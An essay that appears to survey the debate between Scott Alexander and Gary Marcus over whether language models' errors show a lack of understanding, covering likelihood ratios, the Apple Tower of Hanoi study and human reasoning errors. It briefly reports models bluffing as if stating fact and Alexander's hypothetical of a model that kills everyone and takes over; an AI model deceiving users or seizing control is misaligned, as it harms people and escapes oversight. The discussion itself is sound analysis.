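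Nobody has measured how often a system without understanding would miss a typical question of Marcus's, but suppose it is 60 percent of the time. Alexander's five-year-old missed 27 percent. If a system that understands would do about as well as she did, the ratio for one miss is 0.27 ÷ 0.60 = 0.45. If it would instead do as well as an attentive adult, assumed here to miss 2 percent, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.03.

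Someone who starts with even odds and sees a single wrong answer should therefore end up at about 31 percent by the child's standard and about 3 percent by the adult's. The machine's answer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of comparison group.

Right answers count too, and the contrast grows when a whole set of results is considered. The last row of the table is calculated for nine right answers and six wrong ones, which is close to GPT-3's score, and assumes that the questions are independent.

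| | If understanding means doing as well as the child | If it means doing as well as the adult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a question | 27% | 2% (assumed) |
| Likelihood ratio of one miss | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio of one right answer | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of nine right and six wrong | 1.9 | 0.000004 |

The results slightly favour understanding by the child's standard, but by the adult's they count against it by about 230,000 to one. The second figure is unreliable because it assumes that adults miss every question 2 percent of the time. On the Trenton prompt, for instance, a third of Surge AI's workers answered with something other than "English". Still, no plausible correction would bring the adult figure close to the child's.

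The result also depends on the assumed 60 percent. If a shallow pattern matcher would miss only 30 percent of the questions, the child's ratio for a miss rises to 0.9, and the error is almost no evidence about whether the child understands. A question is a good test of understanding only if systems that lack understanding do much worse on it.

The right comparison group depends on the claim being tested. GPT-3's errors are strong evidence against the claim that it understood everyday situations as well as an attentive adult, a claim Alexander never made, but weak evidence against the claim that it understood them as well as a five-year-old. A critic could object that a child's standard is too lenient for a program that writes like an adult. Marcus objects more fundamentally that human error is the wrong standard altogether.

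Alexander has changed the age group he compares language models with. In the post about the five-year-old, he gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors of practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a test. In a later forecast, also preserved by Scene Wiki, he gave a 30 percent chance that Marcus could still find at least three fairly normal situations in which the best models usually make ridiculous errors that a teenager would not. These are reasonable milestones for progress, but they can't all mark the point at which understanding begins, since five-year-olds already understand a good deal.

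### The argument in reverse

In *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, his 2025 satire on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reverses the parity argument by having Iblis test people with an AI critic's methods. Iblis shows God a man who can solve a type of math problem he met in school but not a new one that needs the same function. Another human, misled by the word "bricks", fails to see that two things that each weigh a pound weigh the same. Iblis also asks a woman with a PhD to draw Europe from memory and is unimpressed with the map. He concludes that humans are "obligate bullshitters", and that since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* failed as well, scaling up chimpanzee brains has hit a wall.

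God answers with the excuses AI companies make, saying that the man's working memory holds only about seven items, that the question was ambiguous, and that that version is obsolete. The moderator, a fictional version of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also complains that people miss discoveries, since they speak English all their lives without noticing that its adjectives go in a fixed order, which is why nobody says "an Italian hunting blue little antique beautiful cap".

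The story is a reductio ad absurdum. If Iblis's reasoning were sound, people would understand nothing, but they obviously do understand things, so the reasoning is unsound. This works against anyone who thinks a handful of silly errors settles the matter. It works less well against someone who treats errors as one piece of evidence among others, because readers are already certain that people understand. Suppose they put the odds at a thousand to one. An error with a likelihood ratio of 0.45 lowers those odds to 450 to one, so they are right to remain nearly certain. The same error would lead someone who began with even odds that GPT-3 understands to conclude that it probably doesn't. Both treat the error the same way, but they start from different odds because we know a great deal about people apart from their mistakes on puzzles, and in 2022 there was much less agreement about what explained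 a language model's successes.

People's errors on Iblis's examples are also easier to excuse than some of GPT-2's errors on Marcus's, because the word "bricks" suggests a wrong answer, while nothing in the story of two trophies and then another suggests five.

### From the same errors to the same causes

In his 2026 posts, Alexander shifts the argument from the errors to what produces them. In February, on Astral Codex Ten, he disputed the claim that an AI is "just" a next-token predictor. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about sex. In the same way, he argues, training that rewards prediction doesn't mean that the system thinks only about the next token. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a lack of understanding from the training rule alone, but it doesn't address Marcus's argument from errors, which doesn't depend on that rule.

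Alexander returns to errors in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March. He complains that the word "hallucination" makes the falsehoods of AI systems sound inhuman. "AIs say false things for the same reason you do," he writes, which is that they are guessing. As a schoolboy, he guessed on multiple-choice tests when he didn't know the answer. A student could do the same with an essay, and he makes up an example in which Thomas Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910 and lowers the price of gin. Hardly anyone tries this, because the tiny chance of a better mark isn't worth the embarrassment. AI systems feel no embarrassment, and their training rewards lucky guesses.

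Alexander's 2022 argument about the five-year-old depended on people actually making the machine's errors. Here he can remember only one classmate who ever bluffed like that, so he explains why people don't make the error although they have the same motive. As evidence, he says that researchers who look inside a model during a hallucination find activity in features related to deception. That would suggest that the model in some way registers that it is bluffing. If so, the falsehood shows a fault in what the training rewards and is little evidence of whether the model understands the subject.

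Alexander's account of the training is too simple, though. He writes that a wrong guess goes unpunished, but as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a model in basic training doesn't make a single guess, and its penalty depends on how much probability it gave the right token. In Alexander's example of a sentence that breaks off after "my friend Mr.", the model does best by giving Smith a small probability, Jones a slightly smaller one, and so on, which accurately represents its uncertainty. The bluff comes afterwards, when the program draws one name at random from the list and prints it as though it were a fact. The student who credits Edison with the cotton gin has decided to bluff, whereas a model with only this basic training may have represented its uncertainty quite well but had no way to show it in the one word drawn.

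## Marcus's reply that human error is the wrong standard

Marcus answers the parity argument in a note at the end of his second reply of June 2022. He writes that people are lousy at arithmetic, but that nobody could claim to have built an artificial general intelligence by showing that a machine makes arithmetic errors. One might want AI to copy people exactly, flaws included, or to do better than people at the things they do badly. Marcus thinks the first aim is easy to dismiss, and that Alexander's material on Luria's Uzbek peasants bears only on that aim.

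This reply doesn't address Alexander's argument. He said that GPT-3's mistakes don't show that it lacks a world model, since people who have one make them too. He never said that the mistakes showed that GPT-3 was intelligent. Similarly, many doctors have bad handwriting, so bad handwriting doesn't rule out that someone is a doctor, even though it doesn't show that they are one.

Across the exchange, Marcus also holds that AI should meet a higher standard than people do, that a model can give better answers without gaining a world model, and that nobody can trust a system whose failures they can't predict. The second claim is about understanding, while the other two are mostly about usefulness.

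### Better than people

Marcus gave the fullest version of the higher standard in 2025, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He wrote that we have every right to expect machines to do things we can't, since cars have more stamina than people and calculators don't make arithmetical errors. He has long thought along these lines. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel recalls in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, a 2022 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, that Marcus's book *Kluge* (2008) described the human brain as a cognitive mess and credited computers with advantages such as perfect memory.

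A calculator meets Marcus's standard for arithmetic without understanding anything, and a child who forgets to carry the one may still understand addition quite well. The standard therefore describes what we should want from a machine, and someone could accept all of it and still agree with Alexander about what errors show.

Even for judging usefulness, Marcus's standard doesn't fit every case. Where an ordinary program already does a job perfectly, a language model that sometimes gets it wrong is a step backwards, as Marcus says. But a hospital choosing between a model and an exhausted junior doctor doesn't have the option of a perfect program. It needs to know which of the two makes more mistakes and how serious they are, so human error is the right comparison.

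Marcus doesn't always keep to the higher standard himself. Hoel quotes him as saying that if either of his children routinely made errors like an AI model's, he would take them to a neurologist at once. That remark has force only if healthy children don't make such errors. Marcus is comparing the model with people here, so he can't very well rule out that comparison when Alexander responds with the example of a five-year-old.

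### Better answers without a world model

Marcus attributed GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 to larger collections of text about how people use words. He wrote that "bigger word sequences" help a pattern matcher but don't give it genuine comprehension. He allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt and still have no causal model of the world.

Alexander had conceded much of this on Astral Codex Ten the day before. He imagined an ELIZA 2.0 that no longer greets the user in mid-conversation but still has nothing like human intelligence. He allowed that the new behaviour might arise without a programmer adding it in response to the complaint.

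The detail about the programmer makes this a large concession, because even if OpenAI had never seen Marcus's questions, a later model's right answers would not prove that it understood them.

Alexander also drew a conclusion that is awkward for Marcus. If people have some hidden quality that GPT models lack, he wrote, then none of Marcus's examples bear on it, because each error disappears within a year or two. He overstated the record, since a model still had the lawyer choose the bathing suit in 2022, but his reasoning is good. If more text alone taught GPT-3 to count three trophies, then a system with no world model can count them, and failing to do so is weak evidence that a world model is missing. Each improvement that Marcus credits to data lowers the error rate of systems without understanding. That brings the likelihood ratio of the remaining errors closer to 1, unless systems that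 do understand are improving just as fast.

Marcus also cannot count errors against understanding while giving right answers no weight. He can give a right answer less weight only if he shows that the model could easily have produced it without understanding, for instance because the question or one very like it was in the training text.

Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, supposes that Marcus pictures a system with no grasp of the situation as something like a giant lookup table. Such a table could answer a fixed list of questions. But a story with twelve details, each of which could be any of ten things, has 10¹² versions. GPT-3's training text, which Marcus puts at 450 gigabytes, contains fewer than half that many characters. No table of stored answers could cover all the versions, so a model that got nearly all of them right would have to be using something general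 about the stories, though it might be something shallow, such as a habit of naming the last place mentioned. Marcus's claim can therefore be defended for any short list of questions, including his own, but it gets harder to defend as the questions become more varied and less like the training text.

### Failures nobody can predict

Marcus wrote in 2022 that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 where one had been enough for GPT-3, but that he would be very surprised if GPT-4 were reliable. In 2025 he went further, arguing in *Seven replies* that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem, so users have to test everything constantly.

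This is his best practical argument, because it does not depend on the number of errors. If two programs each get 2 percent of tax returns wrong, but one makes mistakes only on returns with foreign income, an accountant can check just those by hand. The other program's errors could be in any return, so the accountant has to check them all, which may leave no reason to use the program.

Hoel thought the emphasis on reliability was a category error. A person usually gives one considered answer, but a model can make ten attempts in a few seconds and the user can keep the best. If each attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Choosing the best attempt works for pictures, since anyone can see which one came out well, but it doesn't help a patient who receives ten different doses and doesn't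 know which is right.

Hoel also wrote that a model's answers are not "psychologically revealing" in the way a person's are. He meant this as a criticism of Marcus, but it counts equally against Alexander. If a model's errors and a child's errors have such different causes, similar scores are weak evidence that the two have similar abilities.

One of Marcus's later examples shows the trouble with blaming unreliability on a missing world model. *LLMs are not like you and me* describes an AI system that made mistakes about the life of the actor Harry Shearer, although Wikipedia had the facts. Marcus writes that a serviceable world model was available and the system failed to use it. The "world model" here is an encyclopedia article. Failing to consult it is a good reason not to trust the system with biographies, but it is a different fault from having no internal representation of the world.

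### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much more systematic test than Marcus's collections of prompts. It studied reasoning models, which are language models further trained to write out long chains of working before they answer. The researchers gave the models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

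The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, one moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore

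M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

or 127 moves for seven discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the other puzzles, the solver swaps red and blue checkers along a line, rebuilds stacks of blocks, or ferries actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

Shojaee and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the last two with counterparts that didn't write out extended reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the moves, and an attempt failed if any move was wrong.

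On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote out less reasoning, even though they were well short of their output limit. Giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle made almost no difference on either the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

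In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus read the graphs as showing that Claude solved fewer than 80 percent of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight. Random slips at a steady rate would produce a much smaller drop. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so the chance of a perfect run would be roughly squared, falling from 80 percent to 64, for example. The first wrong move with eight discs typically came around move 40 or 50, so the problem got worse with the size of the puzzle even in the early moves.

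The river puzzle supports Marcus better than Hanoi does. Claude was nearly perfect at Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11, and made its first mistake around move four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that larger river puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer examples, though they did not examine the training data. If they are right, success depended more on familiarity than on difficulty, as one would expect from pattern matching.

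### "Humans have trouble too"

Marcus himself raised the reply that many ordinary people would also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, and credited it to an anonymous account on X. This is the parity argument from three years earlier, applied to a harder task.

Marcus's main answer was that computers should meet a higher standard than people. We invented them to do long, tedious calculations reliably, he wrote, and artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with that reliability. In *Seven replies* he accused the models' defenders of a bait and switch, because they promised a machine that would revolutionise the world and then asked for credit when it erred as people do. The charge is fair against anyone who did both, but it doesn't show that the models failed to understand the puzzle. Marcus himself says that any beginning computer science student should be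 able to write a program that solves Hanoi perfectly, and nobody thinks that program understands anything.

His second answer, which does bear on understanding, was that people often fail such puzzles for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a language model with gigabytes of it. This is the right kind of argument, since it tries to show that the same error has different causes in people and machines. But most of those gigabytes hold the network's parameters, and a solver needs a record of where the discs are now. The required answer was a bare list of moves, so a model had to work out the position after the hundredth move from the earlier moves, unless it had written the position down along the way. The fair human comparison would be someone dictating 255 moves with no pegs to look at. Shojaee and colleagues tested no people, so their study doesn't show how people would have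 done.

Iman Mirzadeh, who led the study with Parshin Shojaee, gave Marcus a third answer in a private message that Marcus published. Mirzadeh wrote that the team was not arguing that people have no limits. They had concluded from the models' working that the process wasn't logical, and had found that giving the models the algorithm didn't help. The algorithm result is weaker evidence than it seems. The Hanoi procedure is in many textbooks, so the models may have learned nothing new from it. The procedure for the checkers puzzle only says to try every possible move and back out of dead ends, and following that by hand is about as much work as solving the puzzle.

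### Whether the test was fair

The best-known criticism, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke that Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, but it spread widely as a serious rebuttal. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

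Lawsen also argued that models stop early because the answers are so long. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 discs, so it can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models were ending their answers before reaching the limit. That may have happened on the largest puzzles, where one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", but stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves a sixth of the way through a solution.

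In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as an error-ridden joke. It did contain errors, which Lawsen corrected, but the river crossings that Lawsen called impossible are mathematically impossible, whoever points this out. Only days earlier, Marcus had complained about people who attacked the Apple paper because its first author was an intern.

In revising their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 discs. They replied that performance on the river puzzles had already collapsed at three pairs. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, to test whether unlucky samples in long answers had caused the failures. It solved none of the eight-disc towers, compared with 18 percent when sampling was on.

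In the most useful follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Hanoi puzzle in short stages, each time telling it the current position and asking for only the next few moves. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Length and memory are therefore much weaker explanations for the failure, which makes this better evidence for Marcus than the original experiment. When two copies of the model took turns, performance got worse, and the copies often moved discs back and forth without end.

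The river puzzle gave the opposite result. When tested only on solvable cases, Gemini reliably ferried 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The longest puzzles were therefore not the hardest. The original river scores for six or more pairs did not measure the models' ability.

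Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes the software engineer Sean Goedecke's objection that puzzles like Hanoi call for computer-like rule-following more than for the reasoning needed in mathematics. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Marcus counted such successes as a win for his side, since code is symbolic. He compared the models to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam when the teacher wants to know whether the student understands calculus.

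The comparison is apt, but it also counts against the Apple test. A model could have copied the program from its training text, so writing it is little evidence of understanding. But a teacher testing whether a student understood Hanoi would be unlikely to ask for 255 moves in a row, because a student who understood the method perfectly could still lose track at move 40. A better exam would keep the solution short and change the rules, for example by adding a peg or forbidding one of the moves.

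The developer Simon Willison thought all this was irrelevant. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), he says he cares only whether language models have useful applications today, once people understand their limitations. For him, a model that can write the program has solved the puzzle. The study used models from the first half of 2025, which newer ones have overtaken, so its thresholds are a poor guide to the models available now.

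### Machines that work differently

Steven Pinker, Marcus's former teacher, had distinguished more clearly between the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does and the engineering question of how to build better AI. He did so in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker thought Marcus and Davis's examples addressed the scientific question, since GPT-3's lapses of common sense were one sign that the human mind works differently. He also pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak pretty well after three years, and that baby talk doesn't resemble the output of a half-trained GPT.

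Pinker called human intelligence "a dubious benchmark" for engineering. He asked why engineers should copy a mind with so many conflicting goals, any more than a mechanical engineer would copy the fragile human body. He also thought the idea of general intelligence was meaningless, since a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. He doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the last. Even if it did, he wrote, that would not show that human language works like a GPT.

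On this view, engineers needn't aim at human error, as Marcus says, but human error is central to the science, because a good model of the mind should go wrong where people do. Alexander and Marcus, though, were arguing about whether a machine that works differently from us could still understand, which neither of Pinker's two questions covers. Pinker observes that an airplane can do by other means what a natural flyer does. The airplane still flies, so if understanding is anything like flight, evidence that GPT-3 works differently from a person isn't by itself evidence that it doesn't understand.

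Alexander argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that even if Marcus was right and language models aren't doing what people do, what they do is powerful and dangerous too. He imagined a future GPT-X that kills everyone and takes over the world. Millennia later, alien archaeologists find Alexander the Great and Caesar in its training data and conclude that it was only matching patterns and never showed true intelligence. Alexander wrote "So what?" in response to the aliens' conclusion.

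His view also had historical support. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. But Deep Blue, which could beat a grandmaster, couldn't play checkers.

The fallback keeps the argument about consequences but drops the one about understanding. It also assumes that a pattern matcher could conquer the world, which Marcus would dispute. In 2025 he asked why anyone would expect a model that can't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to work out military strategy. But a system doesn't have to be reliable to be dangerous. One that fails at most of its attempts to break into a power station's computers would be too unreliable to employ, but it would still be a serious threat because it can keep trying.

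By the autumn of 2026 Marcus was also warning of danger. On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that the companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. A week later he predicted that AI would lead to deaths and said that the White House's approach left infrastructure vulnerable, according to Moriarty's Fox Business report, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). In his 2025 essay on the Apple paper he had already refused to entrust global infrastructure to a system that couldn't do arithmetic. That refusal is based on the harm an error would do, and it would be just as reasonable if people made the same error and the machine understood arithmetic.

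## What the errors of tired adults, children and brain-damaged patients show

In his parity argument, Alexander excuses the machine's errors because people make them too. But people get things wrong for different reasons, sometimes because they don't understand. Teachers are often right to fail students for wrong answers, and neurologists are often right to infer from wrong answers that a patient has lost an ability.

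Alexander and Marcus both have to separate competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, partly to explain why people who know a language still make mistakes in it. A tired speaker might say "the key to the cabinets are on the table", because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb. The same speaker knows the rule but didn't apply it, and would hardly ever say "the key are on the table" and would probably correct the longer sentence on reading it back.

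The distinction is easy to abuse, because a determined defender can put any failure down to performance. The psychologist Mary Henle came close to this in 1962. *Looking for logic in all the wrong places* (Counihan, 2008) recounts her view that every apparent error of reasoning comes from how people interpret the premises and the task. If no answer could count against an ability, saying that someone has it would mean little. Anyone who claims that a person has an ability but failed to use it therefore needs evidence besides the failure. Such evidence can come from pointing out the mistake to the person, trying an easier version of the task, or finding out what else the person can and can't do.

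### Readers who are not concentrating

Alexander cites the writer Sarah Constantin for the claim that most adults will make GPT-like mistakes, or overlook them, unless they are concentrating hard. In 2019 Constantin read the samples OpenAI published with GPT-2 and found that they looked perfectly normal when skimmed but contained absurdities on closer reading. In a news story about unicorns, the animals have one distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. In the Tolkien battle scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could already pass for human with readers who weren't paying attention.

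This is evidence about reading, since Constantin overlooked the extra horns but didn't write them. People who proofread badly may still write sensibly. Alexander's phrase "or gloss over" therefore matters a good deal, because the parity argument depends on people making the errors themselves.

One commenter on the essay offered an explanation of the example that counts against Alexander. Readers often miss a repeated "the" because the mind corrects it without their noticing. The commenter suggested the same happens with meaning. Someone who skims a contradictory text forms a consistent picture that doesn't quite match the words. To do that, a reader has to know what unicorns look like and when mornings happen. If the commenter is right, people unknowingly use a world model to correct GPT-2's contradictions, which GPT-2 wrote because it didn't have much of a world model.

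Nobody in the discussion tested this, but researchers could ask people who had skimmed the story how many horns the unicorns had. Readers who had mentally corrected the text should say one, while readers who had only taken in its style should have no clear idea.

Constantin's own lapses do look like failures to use an ability Constantin had. Constantin found Spanish history interesting and easily saw the absurdities in a sample about it, but didn't care about video games and thought a sample about them seemed fine. Another commenter objected that people remain intelligent when they aren't paying attention, because general intelligence is a lasting capacity and concentration is a passing state.

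Two other observations in the essay fit this account less well. Some of Constantin's acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws. Constantin quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who had marked student essays for eighteen years and thought that the median student mostly learns which words go together. When he set an exam question where familiar associations led to a different answer from the underlying theory, most students got it wrong. Students in an exam are presumably concentrating. Their errors are good evidence that they hadn't understood the theory, because Hanson had chosen a question that they couldn't answer correctly by association.

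### Moses and the ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although they know it was Noah's ark. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson, who first studied this "Moses illusion" in 1981, warned people that some questions might be unanswerable. People still gave the tempting answer to 52.3 percent of the distorted questions, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). The illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses in the question. People seem to check the name but accept one that is close enough in meaning.

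Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people. Each person answered 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted, and could always mark a question as having no answer. In the second experiment, the researchers then asked people directly for the relevant facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. Even where people supplied the right name, they had earlier given the tempting answer 52 percent of the time.

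Paying people to be careful made little difference. Those who could earn up to 12 euros fell for 7.8 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for those who earned nothing extra. They didn't get more questions right, but chose "don't know" more often. Erickson and Mattson halved the error rate to 26.5 percent when they put the name first, in the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether it was true. The switch to true or false may account for some of the improvement. Focusing on the right word seems to help much more than trying harder in general.

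This is the best human evidence for the parity argument. Suppose someone who had never heard of Noah would always answer wrongly. Someone who knows about him does so about half the time, so the likelihood ratio of the error is about 0.52, and a single wrong answer only halves the odds that the person knows about Noah. But because the question was designed to mislead, the result is a good reason to be lenient when GPT-3 accepts the premise of a question about when a dead cow will be alive again, and a much weaker reason to be lenient about three trophies on a table.

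In a related illusion, people tend to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" as a normal sentence until someone asks them what it means. They are then often surprised to find that they can't say, as *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* explains. Readers usually settle for an interpretation that is good enough, and they accept this sentence because nothing forces them to work out the comparison.

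### Linda

Alexander also mentions the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? About 85 percent of the students chose the second, which cannot be right, because

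P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller) ≤ P(teller)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so there can't be more of them.

Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied that the students might not have made this mistake. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and "bank teller", set beside "feminist bank teller", suggests a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out the second reading by writing "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. But when Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell from 91 percent to 22 percent, so most people can apply the rule when the wording makes them think of groups.

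Some people don't correct this mistake so easily. Tversky and Kahneman showed another group two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, the other that Linda is more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. About 65 percent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. These people had read the correct argument and still preferred the other, so inattention is a poor explanation of their answers. They may not have grasped the rule, or may still have understood "probable" in the everyday sense.

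Alexander asks whether people who get the Linda problem wrong have a world model. They evidently know a lot about what philosophy students, bank tellers and feminists tend to be like, and this knowledge misleads them. At worst they lack a rule of probability. Their error counts against the view that understanding people requires perfect logic, but it doesn't help explain how a system with a world model could lose track of somebody's keys.

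### Questions put to dreamers

Alexander offered three tentative explanations on Slate Star Codex for why GPT-2's stories resemble dreams. The first draws on a theory by the neuroscientists Hobson, Hong and Friston. A waking brain constantly corrects its predictions against the senses, while a dreaming brain keeps predicting without that correction, much as GPT-2 does when it continues a prompt. The second is that some neural network designs have to generate random material as part of their training, though Alexander admitted he didn't entirely understand this. The third is that dreams are what a bad prediction machine produces. Keeping the characters and setting consistent may be the hardest part of prediction, and so the first ability a brain loses when it runs at, say, 5 percent of its capacity.

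Evidence from later language models favours the third explanation over the first. Like GPT-2, these models continued their texts without any senses to correct them, but they kept track of their characters much better.

Shortly before his wedding, Alexander dreamed that the bride hadn't turned up and that he married a friend instead so as not to disappoint the guests. He compared this with GPT-3's lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court. Marrying the friend made complete sense to him until he woke up, which is why nobody would take the dream as evidence that he doesn't understand weddings. The closest equivalent to waking up for GPT-3 is being given a better prompt.

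Alexander predicted that people would do only moderately well on Marcus's questions if someone asked them in their dreams. He noted that this could be tested, because Konkoly, Appel and colleagues had already questioned sleeping people for *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021). The study involved 36 people and four laboratories. Most of the sleepers who answered were having lucid dreams, meaning they knew they were dreaming, and had signalled this with their eyes. In one case a 19-year-old American heard "8 minus 6" during a nap and answered 2 within three seconds by moving his eyes from left to right twice.

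| Response | Lucid dreams (158 attempts) | Other REM sleep (379 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | 3% | 0.3% |
| Unclear | 18% | 3% |
| None | 60% | 97% |

In lucid dreams, 29 of the 34 clear answers were right. When the dreamers failed, they usually gave no answer, whereas GPT-3 always gave one. These results do not refute Alexander's prediction, because small sums and simple yes-or-no questions are much easier than deciding what to wear to court, and lucid dreamers have the critical awareness that Alexander lacked at his imaginary wedding. In the rest of the REM sleep, Konkoly and colleagues got only two clear answers, one right and one wrong, so nobody yet knows how well ordinary dreamers would do on questions of practical reasoning.

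A correct answer does not always show that the question was understood, which is a problem both for scoring dreamers' answers and for testing machines. A German participant correctly answered "4" to "4 minus 0" but had apparently misheard the question, reporting on waking that it had been "4 plus 0".

### Children who fail one version of a task

Children's errors are harder to interpret than a dreamer's, because a child may not have the ability yet. Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971), in *Culture, Logic, and Thinking*, describe a classic experiment by the psychologists Howard and Tracy Kendler. A child learned that pressing a button on one panel produced a marble and that pressing a button on another produced a steel ball. Separately, the child learned that putting one of these, say the marble, into a third panel released a treat. When the experimenter then asked the child to get the treat,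 few young children pressed the button for the marble and put it into the third panel. The Kendlers concluded that young children don't join the two steps.

Simon Hewson later made the apparatus less mysterious by replacing the buttons with drawers that the children could open and shut. He also used a swapping game to show them that the marbles were interchangeable. Margaret Donaldson reported the results in *Children's Minds* (1978). The success rate rose from 30 to 90 percent among five-year-olds and from 35 to 72.5 percent among four-year-olds. The three-year-olds did slightly worse than before.

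Most of the five-year-olds could evidently make the inference all along, but the machine had confused them. The three-year-olds' result is what one would expect if they couldn't make it yet, but an even simpler version might have shown that they could. Success on an easier version is therefore stronger evidence than failure, because it shows that the child has the ability, as long as that version still requires it.

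That condition can be hard to check. In another experiment, an adult drops a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the child has to catch it. Children under four often put a hand under only one of the two exits, as if they hadn't considered that the ball might come out of the other. Yet *Thinking about possibilities* describes pupil measurements suggesting that infants can represent two alternatives at once even at 14 months. The researchers who measured the pupils suspect that older children understand the possibilities but have trouble planning for them. The other explanation is that infants keep track of the alternatives implicitly but can't yet reason about them. In that case, the easier pupil test measures a different, more basic ability.

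Three-year-olds usually fail to predict that someone who didn't see an object being moved will look for it in the old place. *The Influence of Fantasy on Children's Understanding of Pretense* (Lillard and Sobel, 1998) reports that they sometimes do better when they hide the object themselves, and sometimes don't. Younger children occasionally seem to understand false beliefs at home. Alexander's view that understanding comes in degrees fits these children well, because it makes little sense to insist that a child who shows an ability only in some circumstances must either have it or lack it.

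### Luria's peasants

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria travelled to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia to find out whether schooling and collective farming were changing how people thought. He and his colleagues talked to villagers in tea houses and around campfires, and gradually introduced problems that resembled local riddles. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes telling one villager that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asking what colour the bears there are. The villager had seen a black bear and never any others, and said "we don't talk about what we haven't seen".

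Alexander concludes from such interviews that human minds start with abilities too weak to solve simple logical problems, and that people learn abstract reasoning from their culture if they are old enough, clever enough and awake enough to absorb it.

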